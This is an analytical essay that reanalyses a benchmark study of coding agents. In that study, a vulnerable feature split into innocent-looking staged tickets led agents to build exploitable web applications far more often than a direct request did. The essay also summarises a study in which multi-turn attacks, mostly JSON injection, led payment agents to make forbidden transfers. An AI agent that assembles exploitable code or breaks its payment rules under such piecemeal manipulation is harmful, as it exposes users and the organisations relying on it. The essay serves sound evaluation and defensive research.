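Each staged task began in a fresh session, so the agent had no record of the earlier requests, and part of the gap could come from this lost context. Another part could come from working in several turns, where a turn is one message to the model and its reply. Language models often do worse when they receive a job in pieces than all at once, even if every piece is still in context.

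### Does memory close half of the gap?

In the resumed-session test, Steinberg and Gal let the agent keep the full conversation across the three tasks but still gave it one task at a time. They argue that if lost context caused the gap, the vulnerable rate should have fallen towards zero. For the four agents that also received direct requests, it fell by between 2.0 and 22.6 percentage points:

| Agent | Staged/direct gap | Drop with memory | Share of gap closed | Gap remaining |
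|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 65.5 points | 22.6 points | 35% | 42.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8 points | 15.4 points | 26% | 43.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.4 points | 10.4 points | 20% | 41.0 points |
| GPT 5.4 | 52.5 points | 2.0 points | 4% | 50.5 points |

(The paper's chart implies slightly larger drops for the two Claude models, 15.6 and 10.6 points, which changes their shares by less than one percentage point.)

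Steinberg and Gal conclude that lost context accounts for about 50% of the gap at the median, but the published figures give a median of about 23%. No average of the four shares could reach 50%, because the largest is 35%. GPT 5.3 would have had to drop by about 33 points to close half of its gap, and GPT 5.4 by about 26.

Other definitions don't produce 50% either. Dividing each drop by the agent's staged rate instead of its gap again gives a median of about 23%. The paper also uses "gap" for the difference between an agent's staged rate and the share of vulnerable changes that an AI code reviewer approves. With each model's own approval rate as a reviewer as the baseline, memory closes at most 41% of that gap for any of the four agents. The four drops add up to 50.4 points, but that sum isn't a percentage of the gap, so the match may be a coincidence.

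The results for the remaining agents don't support the claim either. Steinberg and Gal describe the Gemini and Kimi agents as "essentially unmoved" by memory, and none of the five other agents received direct requests, so their gap between staged and direct requests can't be measured.

The lower figure would strengthen the paper's argument that lost context is not the main cause. Even when the agents had memory, each one's staged rate was 41 to 51 points above its direct rate.

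The effect also differs a lot between agents. Memory reduced the number of vulnerable applications by 45 for GPT 5.3 but by four for GPT 5.4, although both models come from the same company and ran in the same harness. A difference of four targets out of 199 could easily be chance. Steinberg and Gal report only vulnerable rates for this test, so it is unclear whether memory led GPT 5.3 to refuse later tasks, write safer code or leave features incomplete.

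### What memory leaves out

The resumed-session test restores only part of the missing context. An agent that remembers earlier tasks still can't see later ones, so during the first task it knows no more than an agent in a fresh session. It sees the whole change only when the third and last task arrives, and by then avoiding the flaw may mean questioning or rewriting its own work. An agent given a direct request sees the whole change before writing any code. A high vulnerable rate with memory therefore doesn't show that seeing the whole change in advance makes no difference.

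Fresh sessions don't remove all context either, because the code carries some of it from one task to the next. This context can make new code less secure, as Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. In one of their experiments, agents filled in a missing part of a real C or C++ project. The task stayed the same, but similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one version than in the other. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average in the version with the less secure code.

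When asked to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. So they often had the knowledge to avoid these flaws but didn't use it while building the feature, which may be one reason why memory of the earlier tasks helped so little.

The comparison with staged requests is only approximate, though. After the first two tasks, Steinberg and Gal's applications can't yet be exploited through the target flaw, so the agent isn't copying a finished example of it. Sun and colleagues' second experiment used web applications, which makes it closer to the staged tests. In that experiment, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure code by only 3.4 percentage points on average.

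### Ordinary coding tasks in one turn and in three

The best matched evidence on security across several turns comes from MT-Sec, a benchmark that Rawal and colleagues released in October 2025. They took 792 ordinary coding tasks and had a language model convert each into three different three-turn conversations, 2,376 in all. Expansion conversations add the program's functions step by step, editing conversations revise an earlier request, and refactoring conversations reorganise code without changing what it does. Three security experts checked the conversations, and the researchers rewrote those that failed.

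The final program has to do the same job as in the one-turn version, so the same functional and security tests apply to both. The model can see all earlier turns. Rawal and colleagues tested 32 models this way and ran GPT-5 in three agent harnesses.

Claude Opus 4 had the highest average score over the three kinds of conversation. Its results were:

| Version | Correct and secure | Correct but insecure | Not correct | Insecure share of correct programs |
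|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 51.9% | 12.7% | 35.4% | 20% |
| Three turns, expansion | 30.8% | 14.7% | 54.5% | 32% |
| Three turns, editing | 41.7% | 13.5% | 44.8% | 24% |
| Three turns, refactoring | 47.7% | 11.1% | 41.2% | 19% |

On the expansion tasks, the share of requests that produced correct and secure code fell by 21.1 points with the extra turns. Programs that no longer worked correctly account for 19.1 of those points, and the share of working programs with a security flaw rose by the other 2.0. That 2.0-point rise is the closest equivalent to a change in the vulnerable rate, because both are shares of all requests.

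The insecure share of correct programs rose by about 12 points, mainly because correct programs fell from 64.6% of the one-turn results to 45.5% of the expansion results. If secure programs equal to 21.1% of all results had stopped working while every insecure one kept working, the insecure share would have risen to 29% with no new flaws.

The effect of working in turns may also be worse than it looks. If splitting the task broke secure and insecure programs equally often, that alone would have left 8.9% of all programs correct but insecure. The actual figure was 14.7%, so working in turns would have added flaws to nearly 6% of all tasks, with most of the increase hidden because so many programs broke. The totals don't show which reading is right, but comparing the one-turn and three-turn results task by task would help.

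In the agent harnesses too, working in three turns made correct and secure code much less common but hardly changed how often the agents produced correct but insecure code. With GPT-5 in Codex, correct and secure code fell from 50.1% to 29.0% on the expansion tasks, while correct but insecure code went from 15.1% to 15.9%. The share of correct but insecure code stayed at 14.8% in Aider, another coding tool, and fell from 18.0% to 17.5% in OpenHands.

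These changes are much smaller than the gaps of 51 to 66 points between staged and direct requests. Broken features might even narrow the gap, since an attack usually can't exploit a feature that doesn't work. The MT-Sec results are therefore good evidence that coding is harder over several turns, but they are weak evidence that turns alone could produce a gap like the one Steinberg and Gal measured.

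Refusals were rare in MT-Sec, but they rose when requests were spread over several turns, whereas in the matched comparison they fell. No model refused a one-turn request, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 2.7% of requests in some of the longer conversations, including harmless ones it had completed in a single turn. Dividing work into turns evidently doesn't prevent refusals by itself. Steinberg and Gal's staged runs probably had almost no refusals more because each task looked innocent than because the work was split up.

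### Is it the length, the wording or the turns?

The length of a three-turn conversation might itself hurt performance. To test this, Rawal and colleagues replaced the first two turns with unrelated coding tasks and put the real request in the last. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct and secure code for 58% of these tasks, compared with 56.8% in a single turn and 38.7% in the expansion conversations. Extra turns hurt this model only when they depended on each other, although some smaller models did slightly worse even with unrelated turns.

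Another control put all three turns of the expansion tasks into one message. This keeps the intermediate steps but gives the model everything before it starts. The share of correct and secure code was:

| Model | Original single prompt | Three turns in one message | Three separate turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 56.8% | 51.8% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.5% | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |

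o4-mini dropped 5.0 points with the extra instructions and another 13.1 when they were delivered one at a time. Separate delivery accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total drop for o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about four-fifths for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the drop from separate delivery may come from the scoring, because Rawal and colleagues had to join the code from all three replies before testing it, which isn't necessary with a single reply.

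Steinberg and Gal could have run the same control by pasting their three tickets, unchanged, into one prompt. With the wording identical, any difference in results would have come from receiving the tasks together.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, used a similar control on a larger scale. They divided instructions for six kinds of task, from Python functions to maths problems, into short pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received the full instruction in one message.

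Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026, conference version) found that models kept 95.1% of their original performance when given all the pieces as a list in a single message. Rewording and lost information therefore explain little of the drop. *Found in Conversation* (2026), a later attempt to train models out of the problem, uses the one-message score as the ceiling because it treats the two versions as carrying identical information.

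Lost context isn't the main explanation either, because the models had the whole conversation as input. When the simulated user repeated every earlier piece of the request at each turn, scores improved but stayed below those for a single message. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to guess at missing details, attempt a full answer too early and then rely too heavily on that attempt.

### Do newer models still get lost?

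The problem persists in newer models. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models and 627 instructions. Delivering the instructions in pieces lowered scores on a 0-to-100 scale by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and between 19.3 and 22.4 for the other three models.

They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies lowered its scores by replacing each reply with the single word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average but fell by 13.3 points on coding tasks. A plausible explanation is that earlier replies in a coding conversation contain useful work, whereas in other tasks they often contain wrong guesses.

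Keeping the conversation might help an agent notice where a series of tasks is heading, but it might also tie the agent to its earlier choices. The resumed-session test measures only the net effect. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, found that accuracy could fall by up to 65% over several turns even with the full context available. Training models to keep a short running summary instead of the growing conversation substantially reduced this loss.

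### When separate requests help

When a conversation reveals one instruction in pieces, the opening request is incomplete, so the model has to guess, and each new piece can make its previous answer wrong. In Steinberg and Gal's queue of tickets, by contrast, each ticket is meant to make sense as a separate engineering task. Laban and colleagues call tests made of self-contained subtasks "episodic" and argue that such tests overestimate what models can do in real conversations.

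The order of the pieces may matter too. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) criticises the original experiment for shuffling them, which could mean asking the model to change a variable before defining it. The conference version, however, describes a simulated user that picks the next piece to fit the conversation. Either way, the 39% drop is a poor estimate of what happens when a developer sends an agent three sensible tasks in a logical order.

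Agents did better with separate requests in a test closer to that situation. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 recent models 61 development tasks from real software projects, all in Claude Code. In one condition, the agent received the complete requirements at the start. In the other, it received them in two to eight stages and kept its code and the conversation throughout. Both conditions used the same final tests.

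The agents completed 40.3% of the tasks when given the full requirements at once and 51.6% when given them in stages. All 12 models did better with staging, by 5 to 20 points. Staging may have helped for reasons other than the form of the request, since each new message gave the agent another round of work. The evaluator also left out any later requirement that the code already met, so the messages focused on what was missing.

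These tests measured whether the software worked, not whether it was secure. But if Steinberg and Gal's agents also finished more of the work under staged requests, some of the gap would come from that rather than from weaker security.

That effect is probably too small to explain the gap. Completion was 1.28 times as high in the staged condition as with the full requirements. Multiplying GPT 5.3's direct vulnerable rate by 1.28 raises it from 20.4% to about 26%, still far below its staged rate of 85.9%. Since MT-Sec found that separate turns made working code less common, the effect on Steinberg and Gal's tasks could go in either direction.

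### Why the shares depend on the order

It is tempting to divide the gap into percentages, with so much for memory, so much for splitting and so much for disclosure. That works only if each cause has the same effect whatever the others are doing. Suppose that researchers tested one agent on all four combinations of splitting and disclosure and found these invented vulnerable rates:

| | One request | Three requests |
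|---|---|---|
| **Flaw disclosed** | 5% | 15% |
| **Flaw not disclosed** | 40% | 60% |

The gap between a direct request that discloses the flaw and staged requests that don't is 60 − 5 = 55 points. There are two ways to get from one to the other by making one change at a time:

- **Split first:** splitting the disclosed request raises the rate from 5% to 15%, and removing the disclosure then raises it to 60%. Splitting accounts for 10 points and disclosure for 45.
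- **Remove the disclosure first:** the rate rises from 5% to 40%, and splitting then raises it to 60%. Disclosure accounts for 35 points and splitting for 20.

Splitting therefore accounts for 18% or 36% of the same gap, and both calculations are correct. They differ because the two causes interact. Splitting adds 10 points if the request discloses the flaw and 20 if it doesn't, so the interaction is

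(60 − 40) − (15 − 5) = 10 points

Those 10 points appear only when the researchers make both changes, and each calculation adds them to the effect of whichever change comes last. Without this interaction, the rate for three undisclosed requests would be 50%, and splitting would account for 10 points in either order.

Averaging the two orders attributes 15 points to splitting and 40 to disclosure. This is a reasonable way to divide the interaction, but splitting does not have a 15-point effect in either situation. A company worried about innocent-looking tickets would want the effect of splitting when nothing discloses the flaw, which is 20 points here. Reporting all four rates lets readers calculate the comparison they need.

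Real agents could plausibly show this kind of interaction. If a prompt openly describes a flaw, an agent may refuse it whether the work arrives in one piece or three, so splitting the work would have little effect. When the prompts look harmless, the agent has to notice the flaw itself, and seeing the whole feature at once might help much more.

The effect of memory may also depend on disclosure. Steinberg and Gal measured it only for innocent-looking tasks, and memory might have made almost no difference if each task had openly described the flaw. Testers can measure this effect only when the work is split, because a single request has no earlier conversation to forget. The drop of 2.0 to 22.6 points is therefore the effect of memory on split work. The other 41 to 51 points combine the effects of splitting, disclosure and any other difference between the direct and staged prompts, and no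 published result separates them.

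## How precise are the figures, and how far do they carry over?

The published rates, which the calculations so far have treated as exact, are estimates from a limited number of runs, on selected targets, with models that newer ones have since replaced. The direct rates are the least certain, because Steinberg and Gal don't state how many direct requests they sent.

### How many direct requests were there?

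None of the three non-zero direct rates matches a whole number of cases out of 199 runs. Opus 4.6's reported rate is 1.9%, but three cases would give 1.5% and four would give 2.0%.

If all the agents received the same number of direct requests, and no more than 199, only three totals fit:

| Direct requests per agent | Opus 4.6 (1.9%) | GPT 5.4 (9.3%) | GPT 5.3 (20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
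| 108 | 2 | 10 | 22 |
| 162 | 3 | 15 | 33 |
| 796 (all 199 targets, four times each) | 15 | 74 | 162 |

The last row shows a fourth possibility. The paper describes combining each target's three tasks into one prompt, which suggests that the direct test covered all 199 targets, but it doesn't mention repeating the direct runs.

The agents may also have had different totals, for instance if some runs crashed. GPT 5.3's rate could be 10 out of 49, and GPT 5.4's could be 4 out of 43. Even so, Opus 4.6's rate of 1.9% can't come from any total between 163 and 199, because no whole number of cases would round to it. Unless the researchers repeated runs or misprinted the rate, at least 37 targets have no counted result for Opus 4.6 on direct requests.

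A total of 54 is the simplest explanation, but this is an inference. The paper's list of released materials includes no individual run results that could confirm it.

### How wide are the margins?

The usual 95% interval for a rate p from n runs is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The formula works poorly for rates near zero. Sonnet 4.6 had no vulnerable direct runs, so its interval is 0% to 0%, even though 54 runs can't prove that the model never fails. For Opus 4.6, with one case in 54, the interval starts at −1.7%.

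Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated data where they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also prefers for small yes/no samples. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

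(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

It never extends below 0% or above 100%, and it keeps a sensible width when the count is zero. If each agent received 54 direct requests, the intervals are:

| Agent | Direct cases | Direct rate | Staged rate | Staged/direct gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 11 of 54 | 12% to 33% | 80% to 90% | 52 to 75 points |
| GPT 5.4 | 5 of 54 | 4% to 20% | 55% to 68% | 40 to 61 points |
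| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 54 | 0% to 7% | 52% to 65% | 49 to 65 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 54 | 0.3% to 10% | 46% to 60% | 41 to 58 points |

(The last column combines the two Wilson intervals by Newcombe's hybrid score method, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as an improvement on the usual formula.)

The gap between direct and staged requests is large for every agent, even allowing for sampling error, but the intervals overlap too much to tell which agent's gap is largest. GPT 5.3's direct rate is about twice GPT 5.4's, but with only 11 cases against 5, the difference could easily be chance. Sonnet 4.6's direct rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

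### Which staged rate belongs with the direct one?

These intervals assume that the researchers picked the directly tested targets at random. If they tested only 54 targets directly, the fair comparison is with the staged rate on those same 54, which the paper doesn't give.

The staged totals limit what that rate could be. GPT 5.3 produced 28 secure applications in its 199 staged runs. Even if the 54 targets included all 28, the other 26 would be vulnerable, for a staged rate of 48%. Opus 4.6 produced 93 secure applications, so all 54 could in principle be among them, and its staged rate on that subset could be zero. The limits become more useful if the direct test covered more targets:

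| Agent | Lowest staged rate on 54 targets | On 108 targets | On 162 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 48% | 74% | 83% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0% | 30% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 24% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 14% | 43% |

Opus 4.6's staged rate on the 54 targets tested directly could be zero only if the choice of targets was very unlucky. If Steinberg and Gal drew those targets at random, the staged rate on them would fall between about 42% and 65% in 95% of draws, far above the direct rate of 1.9%. Choosing targets for convenience, such as the applications that were quickest to run, could move the staged rate further in either direction. Steinberg and Gal could settle what the rate was by publishing the list of targets they tested directly.

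### Counting targets in pairs

Even on identical targets, two overall rates leave out useful information. Suppose that two invented experiments each test 20 targets in both forms. In each experiment, 12 targets are vulnerable under staged requests and 6 under direct ones, a gap of 30 points. The targets could still overlap in different ways:

| Result for the target | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
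|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable under both forms | 6 | 1 |
| Vulnerable only when staged | 6 | 11 |
| Vulnerable only when direct | 0 | 5 |
| Vulnerable under neither | 8 | 3 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no results, uses only the targets where the two forms of request gave different results. If the form made no difference, each of these targets would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In experiment 1, all six went the same way, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. In experiment 2, they split 11–5, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time. So the first experiment is fairly good evidence of a real difference and the second is weak evidence, although their overall rates are identical.

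These figures come from the exact McNemar test. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that exact tests tend to give p-values that are too large. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives p-values of 1.6% for experiment 1 and 14% for experiment 2.

GPT 5.3's result appears robust to the choice of targets. In the least favourable set of 54, 26 applications would be vulnerable under staging and 11 under direct requests, with no target vulnerable under both. By the same test, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time, so some gap would remain likely even in that contrived case. For the other three agents, the conclusion depends on how the researchers chose the targets.

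### Ten applications, one run per target

The intervals above also treat the 199 targets as independent, but the targets come from only ten applications. Targets in the same application share its framework, coding style and existing safeguards, so an agent that does well on one may do well on the others. If so, an extra target in the same application adds less information than a target in a new application.

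*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction called the clustered standard error, which adds the correlations between results in the same group to the usual variance. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error.

The average target in MOSAIC-Bench shares its application with 26 others. If any two results from the same application have a correlation of ρ, the correction simplifies to

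clustered variance ≈ usual variance × (1 + 26ρ)

Even a correlation of 0.05 would make the interval about 1.5 times as wide, so Opus 4.6's staged interval would grow from 46%–60% to roughly 43%–64%. The 0.05 is hypothetical, and estimating the real correlation would require results for each target. Even with those results, ten applications are very few for this method. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the clustered formula also gave intervals that were too narrow on small samples, while a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups did not.

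Clustering may affect the gap between direct and staged requests less than it affects the individual rates. If one application is unusually easy to get wrong under both forms of request, much of that effect cancels out when testers subtract one result from the other.

Chance also enters through the runs themselves, because an agent's results vary between attempts and each staged rate comes from a single run per target. Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty:

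variance of the overall rate = (variance between targets + average variance within a target / K) / number of targets

Here K is the number of runs per target. More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where the targets' true success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, running each target twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of targets.

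Results can vary enough between runs to matter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of programming tasks and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of agents that repeatedly modify web applications, Sonnet 4.6 was among the least consistent of the models that were run three times, while the newer Claude Fable 5 was the most consistent.

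Such variation can't explain gaps of more than 50 points, but it does make differences of a few points hard to interpret.

The ranking of the nine agents is also uncertain. Miller gives an example with 198 questions, almost the same as the number of targets here. For a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models, they would have to differ by about 13 points with one run per question, or about 7 points with ten. (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5, but one step uses a variance of 1/9 where the example's inputs give 1/12.) Seven of the nine agents have staged rates within 10 points of each other, from Kimi K2.6 at 68.7% to Sonnet 4.6 at 58.8%, so their order means little. GPT 5.3's 17-point lead over Kimi is more likely to be real.

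### How the 199 targets were chosen

A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the same quantity, but a reader may want a different one. For example, a company might want to know how often ordinary tickets lead to vulnerable software, but Steinberg and Gal did not sample ordinary tickets.

The researchers rejected roughly 200 candidate tasks, about 45% because the exploit did not work reliably, 25% because the task did not divide at plausible engineering boundaries, and 20% because they were near-duplicates. The first two criteria probably raise the staged rate, because they remove targets that are hard to exploit or that would look odd as separate tickets. Removing near-duplicates has no obvious effect on the rate.

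The selection of targets may also widen the gap, because the researchers kept targets that worked well as staged requests and apparently had no similar requirement for the direct ones.

The effect could be large. If none of the rejected candidates would have added to Opus 4.6's 106 vulnerable applications, its rate over all 400 or so candidates would have been 27% instead of 53%. Even 27% would not be a base rate for ordinary work, because all the candidates were attempts to create a vulnerability. Steinberg and Gal also caution against reading their results as base rates.

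The results are also limited to web applications. The paper lists mobile apps, embedded software and operating-system kernels among the areas it doesn't cover.

A "council" of four language models proposed the candidate targets for the test, and three of those models, Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the nine agents tested. The targets might therefore suit or disadvantage particular models. Steinberg and Gal checked this by comparing average staged rates, excluding broken builds. The three council members averaged 60.1% and the other six agents 69.9%. They conclude only that they found no detectable advantage at this sample size.

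That caution is warranted because 13 of the 84 ways to choose three of the nine agents (15%) give a difference at least this large in either direction. GPT 5.3's unusually high rate also accounts for part of the difference. The other agents average 66.7%.

The direction of the difference is also hard to interpret. A model might propose flaws that it recognises easily, then avoid them when it writes the code. The circularity would then explain its lower rate, so the lower rate wouldn't be evidence against circularity. The comparison group also includes Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, which come from the same companies as the three council members and may share their blind spots. A stronger check would use targets written by people, or by models from companies whose agents are not in the test.

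### What an average can hide

An average gap of 50 points could mean that staging matters for most targets or that it has a very large effect on a few kinds of target. A study of payment agents shows how misleading an average can be.

Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, replayed 4,371 attacks from a public contest where people tried to make an AI agent in a simulated bank send money to recipients that its rules did not allow. Fourteen models received each attack in two forms, as the attacker's final message alone and as the attacker's full sequence of messages. Without any outside check on payments, the forbidden transfers at the three levels with restricted recipients were:

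| Category of attack | Final message only | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| JSON injection, named after a data format | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| Claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
| Six other categories | 3 of 5,067 | 2 of 4,939 |
| All | 10 of 39,324 | 130 of 37,518 |

Overall, the full sequence made success about 14 times as likely. Without the JSON category, it made success only about twice as likely, and that increase is based on 9 cases compared with 18.

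The contest produced the attacks in sessions, each an independent attempt by one participant. A single trick, used in 103 attempts from eight sessions, accounts for 111 of the 130 successes with the full sequence. Uchibeke calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole sessions, because the thousands of replays draw on a few people's ideas and are not independent observations.

Uchibeke founded the company that develops the payment check tested in the same study, but the figures above come from runs without that check. The study's comparison also differs from the one in MOSAIC-Bench because the final message alone, unlike a direct request, may leave out information from earlier messages.

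Steinberg and Gal's overall rates could mask similar concentration. Opus 4.6 produced 106 vulnerable applications, and the three largest applications contain exactly 106 targets. In principle, though this is very unlikely, it could have failed on every target in those three and on none in the other seven. The paper charts success rates by application, but it reports the direct results only as one rate per agent. If there were 54 direct runs per agent, spread over 31 types of flaw, most types would have only one or two runs, too few to show where the gap is large or small.

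### Do the results apply to newer models?

Newer models have replaced all four agents in the matched comparison. By September 2026, Uchibeke was testing Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The other five agents came from Google, Moonshot, Zhipu and Minimax, which have also released newer models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

There appears to be no published rerun of the matched comparison on any of these models. The nine older agents' staged rates did not follow release date, so there is no clear trend to extrapolate from.

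Results from one model can be a poor guide to another. In APort Vault, 73 of 2,809 attacks succeeded against at least one of fourteen models when replayed as a full sequence, but only 12 succeeded against more than two. MOSAIC-Bench shows much more overlap. Targets that were exploitable under at least one of the four matched agents were exploitable under 2.7 on average. This overlap makes it more plausible that some of the same targets would also be exploitable under newer models, though the four agents come from only two companies and appeared within a short period.

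A rerun would also need targets that no developer has seen. Steinberg and Gal suggest that developers use the public benchmark as a signal in safety training, so a newer model could do well on the original 199 targets because it had learned those particular ones.
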